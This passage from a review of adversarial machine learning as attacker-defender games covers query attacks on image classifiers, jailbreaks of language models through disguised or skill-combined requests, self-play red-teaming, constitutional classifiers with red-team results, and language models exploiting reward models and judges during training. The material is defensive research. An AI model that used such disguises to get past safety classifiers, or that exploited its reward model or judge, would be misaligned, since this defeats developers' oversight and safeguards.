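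| Attack | Limit on | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Distance | 82.68% | 0.94% |
| Bandit | Largest change | 98.03% | 28.12% |
| Square | Distance | 87.76% | 4.15% |
| Square | Largest change | 99.38% | 30.71% |
| Sign | Largest change | 98.97% | 14.53% |

The defended network was just as accurate on unaltered images. Results on ImageNet were similar, though AAA did better against some attacks on a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

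Javeri and colleagues ran adaptive tests on that transformer by modifying Square Attack either to average repeated answers or to alternate between lowering and raising the displayed margin. The more successful version worked on 30.12% of images with gradient confusion and 40.53% with AAA. Both techniques come from earlier papers, so neither targets the way gradient confusion distorts the scores. The ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 12.38% or 33.83% of images against the same defended network, depending on the type of limit. An attack designed for gradient confusion might do considerably better, and a decision-based attack could ignore the altered scores.

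### What honest users lose

Keeping the predicted class the same protects accuracy, but many users also rely on the scores. A hospital might send every scan with a confidence below 90% to a specialist. Suppose a model with two classes computes its confidence from the margin in the usual way. A true margin of 4.0 means a confidence of 98%, but Dashed Line Defense displays a margin of 0.6, or 65%. For an almost identical scan with a true margin of 4.1, it would display a confidence of 99%. The hospital would then send only the first scan to a specialist, for no medical reason.

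Gradient confusion also distorts the scores considerably. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes to the output probabilities added up to 0.58 per image on average, which is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability between classes. The average total for AAA was 0.28, about half as much. The 0.58 also exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, presumably because the method rescales the probabilities after the search.

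AAA may not have this drawback. Chen et al. report that it makes the scores better calibrated, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time.

The learner can keep the true scores for its own decisions, such as when to abstain, and alter only what it sends out. This works for a spam filter, whose users rarely see scores. If customers pay for a model partly for its confidence estimates, the learner could give the true scores to customers it trusts. An adversary may then try to become a trusted customer or take over a trusted account.

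### Query limits and prices

A sender who has to probe a filter before evading it pays more than the transformation cost. The full cost is

*c*(*x*, *x′*) + (queries × price per query) + (accounts lost × cost of opening one)

If each account costs £1 to open, an attack that loses 392 accounts to the account-based detector costs £392. That would deter someone who wants to get one picture past a moderation filter, but perhaps not someone who can reuse the result many times.

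Charging per query works best against attacks that need many queries. Suppose a provider charges a tenth of a penny per message. Probing with 9,000 messages, the smallest median in Lowd and Meek's experiment, would cost £9, and the phishing attack that needed about 120 queries would cost 12p. Sending the finished message to a million people would cost £1,000, so the charge would discourage bulk spam mainly by making the mailing itself expensive. It would do little against a fraudster with one valuable target, and legitimate newsletters would have to pay it too.

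A cap on queries can limit how well an adversary hides its changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack. The average distance from the original image was 20.01 at the start and fell to 3.42 after 1,000 queries, 1.43 after 2,000 and 0.41 after 5,000. If people notice changes larger than 3, a cap of 1,000 queries would keep the average altered image noticeable.

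With its standard settings, a second attack, Guessing Smart, still had an average distance of 7.26 after 5,000 queries, so even a cap of 5,000 would look safe. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tuned the settings automatically, the attack reached 1.26 within 1,000 queries. A learner who chose the cap by testing the standard version would set it far too high.

### When both sides adapt

That tuning was part of a larger experiment in which the attacker and defender both learned by playing against each other. An Adversarial Markov Game is a game of many turns in which each side sees only part of the situation. The attacker sends a query, and the defender either answers truthfully or gives the model's second choice. After each answer, the next query is equally likely to come from the attacker or an ordinary user, and the defender isn't told which.

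Both sides improve by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. The attacker earns rewards for bringing its altered image closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. It controls the attack's settings, such as step sizes, and in the harder contests it can also disguise its queries with transformations such as rotation. The defender earns rewards for giving false answers to attack queries and loses some for giving them to ordinary queries. It controls how similar a query must be to the last detected attack query to get a false answer.

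If one side's strategy stays fixed, the other side faces an ordinary learning problem, and solving it gives a best response. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used this to train each side against the strongest opponent found so far. They then tested every pairing of opponents on the same 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, with up to 5,000 queries for each. An attack counted as successful if its final distance was at most 3.

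| Attacker | Defender | Guessing Smart succeeds | HopSkipJump succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed by hand | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed by hand | 93% | 85% |
| Standard | Blacklight | 0% | 15% |
| Learning | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |
| Standard | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Learning | Learning, best run for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
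| Learning | Learning, best run for the defender | 0% | 1% |

A defence tested only against the standard HopSkipJump attack would seem to reduce attack success from 100% to 7%, but an adversary who adapts to the defence succeeds 85% of the time. The learner has to deploy the defence before the adversary chooses an attack, so what matters is the success rate of the best attack against it. Testing one fixed attack gives only a lower bound on that rate. Even a network with no defence would seem 95% safe if tested only against the standard Guessing Smart attack, as the first row shows.

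Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded against Blacklight on half of their CIFAR-10 images, while Lee and colleagues recorded no successes with the same attack on theirs. The two teams used different networks and test conditions, so a failed attack in one experiment is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

Defences that learn can also be overrated. OARS, an attack not used in training, succeeded half the time against the defender trained against the learning HopSkipJump attack. Retraining the defender against OARS reduced the attack's success rate to 5%.

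*On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, a shorter paper by the same team, argues that an adversary can exploit any fixed strategy in such a game. This is too strong if it means that fixed defences always fail. A well-chosen mixed strategy limits the adversary's success even if the adversary knows the probabilities, and in the table the frozen defender still kept HopSkipJump to 2%. The hand-set defence failed because nobody had chosen it with the adversary's best response in mind.

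The learning defender lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 0.3 percentage points. But the ordinary queries were separate photographs with some added noise, not camera frames or other series of similar images, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms like Blacklight's. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also allowed only one attack at a time. When both sides learn at once, they aren't guaranteed to settle on stable strategies, and HopSkipJump's success varied between 1% and 23% across runs. The attacker could choose only among settings and transformations the researchers had given it, so an adversary who invents a new way to disguise queries might succeed more often.

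## Language models and reward models as the queried learner

An adversary can manipulate a prompt to a language model much as a spam sender manipulates an email. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but someone who wants a refused answer can reword the request, see how the model responds and try again. As in the Stackelberg games, the developer usually moves first, by releasing the model.

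Transformation costs are harder to carry over, because researchers have no agreed measure of distance between prompts. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) instead use another language model to judge whether a reworded prompt still asks for the same thing as the original. The attacker gets no credit for a prompt that doesn't. This serves the same purpose as the earlier condition that an altered spam message must still advertise the sender's product, provided the judge notices when the meaning has changed.

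Disguising a query can also hurt the adversary by making the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of them correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% under one kind of disguise and 49% under another.

A language model's answer can be partly useful, unlike a spam filter's decision to deliver or block a message, so researchers have to decide how much help counts as a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues graded answers against a list of expected points and counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. An agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as sending email, can also do harm without writing anything harmful.

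When an agent reads an email or web page written by a stranger, the adversary may be the stranger rather than the user. In that case, the user wants the task done properly, so closing their account or charging them for each query would punish the wrong person.

Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, models a sender and a receiver who both use language models. The sender picks a prompt that makes its model write a message. The receiver then picks a prompt for reading the message, and its own model chooses an action. Unlike the leader in a standard Stackelberg game, the sender can only guess how the receiver will respond, and it draws that guess from a family of possible receivers. At equilibrium, the sender's prompt is the best one given the guess, and the guess matches the receiver's real behaviour as closely as the family allows. Zhu's example is a phishing email aimed at one person. The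 equilibrium describes how the two sides behave, but not how a developer could make the receiver safer.

### A game of disguised requests

In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the available disguises instead of measuring how far a prompt has moved. Their attacker wants one of several forbidden answers, called intents, and intent *i* comes up with probability *p*(*i*). The attacker hides the intent behind a combination of *k* skills, where a skill is any kind of task the model can do well. The defender checks both the prompt and the answer, and may block the exchange. The attacker scores 1 if the exchange gets through and 0 if it doesn't, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

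The defender has a budget of *c* units of effort to spread over all pairs of an intent and a combination. One unit is enough to catch one pair every time, and half a unit catches it half the time. Effort against one combination may also help against others:

chance of catching intent *i* behind combination *s* = the smaller of 1 and [ the sum over all combinations *t* of *T*(*t*, *s*) × the effort spent on *i* and *t* ]

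where *T*(*t*, *s*) is the share of the effort that transfers from *t* to *s*.

The main result assumes no transfer between combinations. The attacker will choose whichever combination has the least protection, so the defender should protect them all equally. It also does best to spend the whole budget on the most common intent. If there are *N* combinations and *N* is at least *c*, the attacker's average success at equilibrium is

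1 − (*c*/*N*) × [ the largest *p*(*i*) ]

Suppose there are ten skills, three intents with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a budget of 2.

| Skills in each combination | Number of combinations | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 45 | 97.8% |
| 3 | 120 | 99.2% |

The attacker's advantage comes from the number of combinations, which grows quickly with *k* while the budget stays the same. This advantage depends heavily on the assumption of no transfer. If effort against one combination protected equally well against all of them, two units would fully cover the two most common intents, and the attacker would succeed only 20% of the time, however many skills it combined.

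Wu and colleagues also analyse a version with some transfer, in which answers become less useful as the attacker adds skills. This loss of usefulness acts like a transformation cost, so beyond some point the attacker no longer benefits from adding skills. Neither version includes honest users, so the budget has to represent the harm of wrongful refusals as well as training and computing costs.

Since a larger budget helps so little without transfer, Wu and colleagues propose misleading the attacker about where the filter is weak. For example, the system could appear to accept a malicious request but return a harmless, uninformative answer. The attacker settles on a combination that looks unprotected, and the defender concentrates its effort there. In the example, two units cover that combination for the two most common intents, and the attacker's success falls to 20%, which is the same as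 with perfect transfer and the lowest rate the budget allows.

The proof assumes that the attacker believes the false signal and never checks it. An attacker who noticed that the answers were useless could switch to any other combination, which the defender would have no effort left to protect.

Wu and colleagues gave the attacker ten skills and 100 harmful requests, and counted how often it got an at least somewhat helpful answer past a filter. It succeeded 52% of the time against GPT-4, compared with 31% for the best of four existing attacks. Against GPT-3.5, success rose from 20% with two skills to 31% with five and 45% with ten. Combining two skills at a time raised it only to 50%. If the no-transfer formula held and the attacker could use all 45 pairs, its failure rate would have dropped from 55% to about 12%. The small improvement suggests that protection transfers between disguises,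 or that combined disguises make the answers less useful.

The researchers simulated a deceptive filter by forcing the attacker to use the combinations that the defence had handled best. This cut the attacker's success by 40% to 71%, depending on the model, though it still succeeded about 31% of the time against GPT-4. The test measures how much deception would help the defence if it worked, but not whether an attacker would be deceived.

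### Training an attacker and a defender together

Developers can also have one language model write attacks while another learns to resist them, much as adversarial training does with images. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles. It first acts as the attacker and rewrites a harmful or harmless request, then acts as the defender and answers the new prompt. A judge model checks whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Half the original requests are harmless, so the model can't do well by refusing everything.

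Liu and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game and prove that at a Nash equilibrium the judge would rate the answer to every prompt as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If any prompt produced an answer with a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and push the average below zero, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, and real training doesn't reach the equilibrium.

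Paulus and colleagues train the attacker and defender as separate models, arguing that a model able to write effective attacks is itself unsafe. They reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, rather than making the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

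In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also use two models, but they train the attacker alone first and then update the two in turns. If the attacker isn't trained first, the defender wins too easily and learns less.

The table shows results for the defender, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, and DAN is a separate collection of attacks.

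| Method | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, with a larger attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

Paulus and colleagues used a different judge for these tests, so small differences between the rows mean little. The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on the model. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although it answered slightly more on another test.

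Defences that did well against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones, so Paulus and colleagues also ran three attack methods that adapt to the model. The attacks' success rates fell from 45–62% to 7–25%. Liu and colleagues' training was much less effective against one adaptive method, whose success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 88% to 80%.

It isn't clear how much the defender gains from training against an attacker that keeps improving. When Paulus and colleagues used an attacker that never got better at attacking, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker improved. On another benchmark the rates were almost the same, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Liu and colleagues found a larger gap with a 14-billion-parameter model, where attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 50.5% of the time after training on fixed attacks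 and 37.2% after self-play.

An improving attacker may also keep reusing whatever works. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, and they think this may explain their defender's weaker results on DAN. Liu and colleagues saw such repetition mainly when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. One tactic made up 86% of the attacks in that setting, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

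Liu and colleagues found that self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training only the defender. Paulus and colleagues trained models of seven or eight billion parameters for up to 48 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, or up to 768 processor-hours.

### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and add separate classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate training examples from it. The answer classifier updates its score after every word or part of a word, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

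In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of attack attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, and estimate that the participants spent over 3,000 hours on it. No participant got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype achieved this while refusing far more ordinary requests than the later system.

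Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier is harder to fool if it reads the answer together with the prompt. This took about 50% more computation than their version of the older system, so they added a linear classifier, similar in form to the early spam filters, that screens every exchange first. It adds almost no computation because its features are numbers that the language model already computes while writing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a small language model trained as a classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

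The combined system needs 3.5% as much computation as their version of the older system. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

The evidence that the new system is also more robust is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight target questions. But experts outside the testing programme had found such attacks on an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues say no defence is perfectly robust.

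### Reward models under optimisation pressure

Language models can act as adversaries during their own training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the learner in this setting, and the language model's answers are the queries.

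A language model can exploit a reward model's errors without intending an attack. If the language model writes 100 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. Training then makes answers like it more common. Over many rounds, the outputs drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, much as a score-based attack moves an image towards a misclassification. The contest isn't zero-sum, though, because where the reward model is right, a higher score also means a better answer.

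*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR AI, argued that every machine-learning system of the time with a non-trivial task was probably exploitable. FAR AI researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system use helper models to train or check it. If a helper provides the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper.

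FAR AI subjectively rated the risk of exploitation as high for reward models, and as low to medium for systems that only imitate examples and for tools that audit a system without training it. People can correct a reward model during training, but the system being trained may find new errors faster than people can fix them, or learn to mislead people too. FAR AI therefore favoured alignment methods that still work when helper systems such as reward models are vulnerable.

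The same pressure applies to the judges in self-play. Paulus and colleagues normally have the judge compare two answers. When it scored each answer separately, the rewards looked better during training, but WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time instead of 8.5%. They take this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the judge. Liu and colleagues checked for the same problem by training with one judge and testing with another, and the defender still improved.

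Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use optimisation pressure to find errors that people could then correct. They study preference models, which estimate the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. They train five such models and look for pairs of answers on which the models disagree, since disagreement may indicate an error.

Two language models play a zero-sum Stackelberg game. Given a prompt *x*, the Leader writes an answer *y*. The Follower sees it and writes an alternative *y′*. If *V*(*x*, *y*, *y′*) is the variance of the five predictions, the Leader tries to minimise

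the largest average of *V*(*x*, *y*, *y′*) that any Follower could achieve

Both players also incur a penalty for moving away from their starting behaviour. With these penalties, the game has exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the Follower's probability of writing *y′* is proportional to the starting probability of *y′* times e^(*V*/*τ*), where *τ* is the strength of the Follower's penalty. For example, if two alternatives start out equally likely, have variances of 0.2 and 0.6 on a rescaled measure, and *τ* is 0.2, the Follower picks the second about 88% of the time.

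The algorithm, Stackelberg Mirror Descent–Ascent, starts both players at their original behaviour and repeats these steps:

1. For each possible answer from the Leader, calculate the average disagreement that the current Follower would produce, minus the Follower's penalty.
2. Shift the Leader's probabilities towards answers for which this value is low.
3. Shift the Follower's probabilities towards alternatives that produce more disagreement.

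Each shift also pulls the player partly back towards its starting behaviour. The Follower adapts faster, so the Leader learns against something close to a best response. Formenti and colleagues prove that both players approach the equilibrium at a steady rate. If the Leader's bound shrinks by 10% per step, 50 steps reduce it by 99.5%. The proof covers only games small enough that every possible answer can be listed, so for language models they use an approximate version of the method.

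In the experiments, another language model, not people, supplied the "correct" preferences. Disagreement predicted error moderately well. The five models' average prediction was wrong on 40.6% of the comparisons in the top tenth for disagreement, compared with 24.3% of all comparisons. The next table compares the Leader and Follower before and after training. "High disagreement" means more disagreement than in 90% of the untrained pair's comparisons.

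| Share of comparisons | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement and wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Wrong at any level of disagreement | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong, so the trained pair is more useful if generating comparisons is the bottleneck. If human labels are scarce, the untrained pair looks like the better source. About 44 of every 100 comparisons flagged from its output were errors, compared with about 30 for the trained pair. Counting only errors where the correct preference was clear, the figures are roughly 26 and 21.

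Formenti and colleagues used small models and haven't yet tested whether correcting the errors makes a preference model more robust. Measuring disagreement also fails to catch errors that all five models share. Even in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement, the five models' average prediction was wrong 8% of the time. A language model trained on these predictions could drift towards such errors without causing the five models to disagree.
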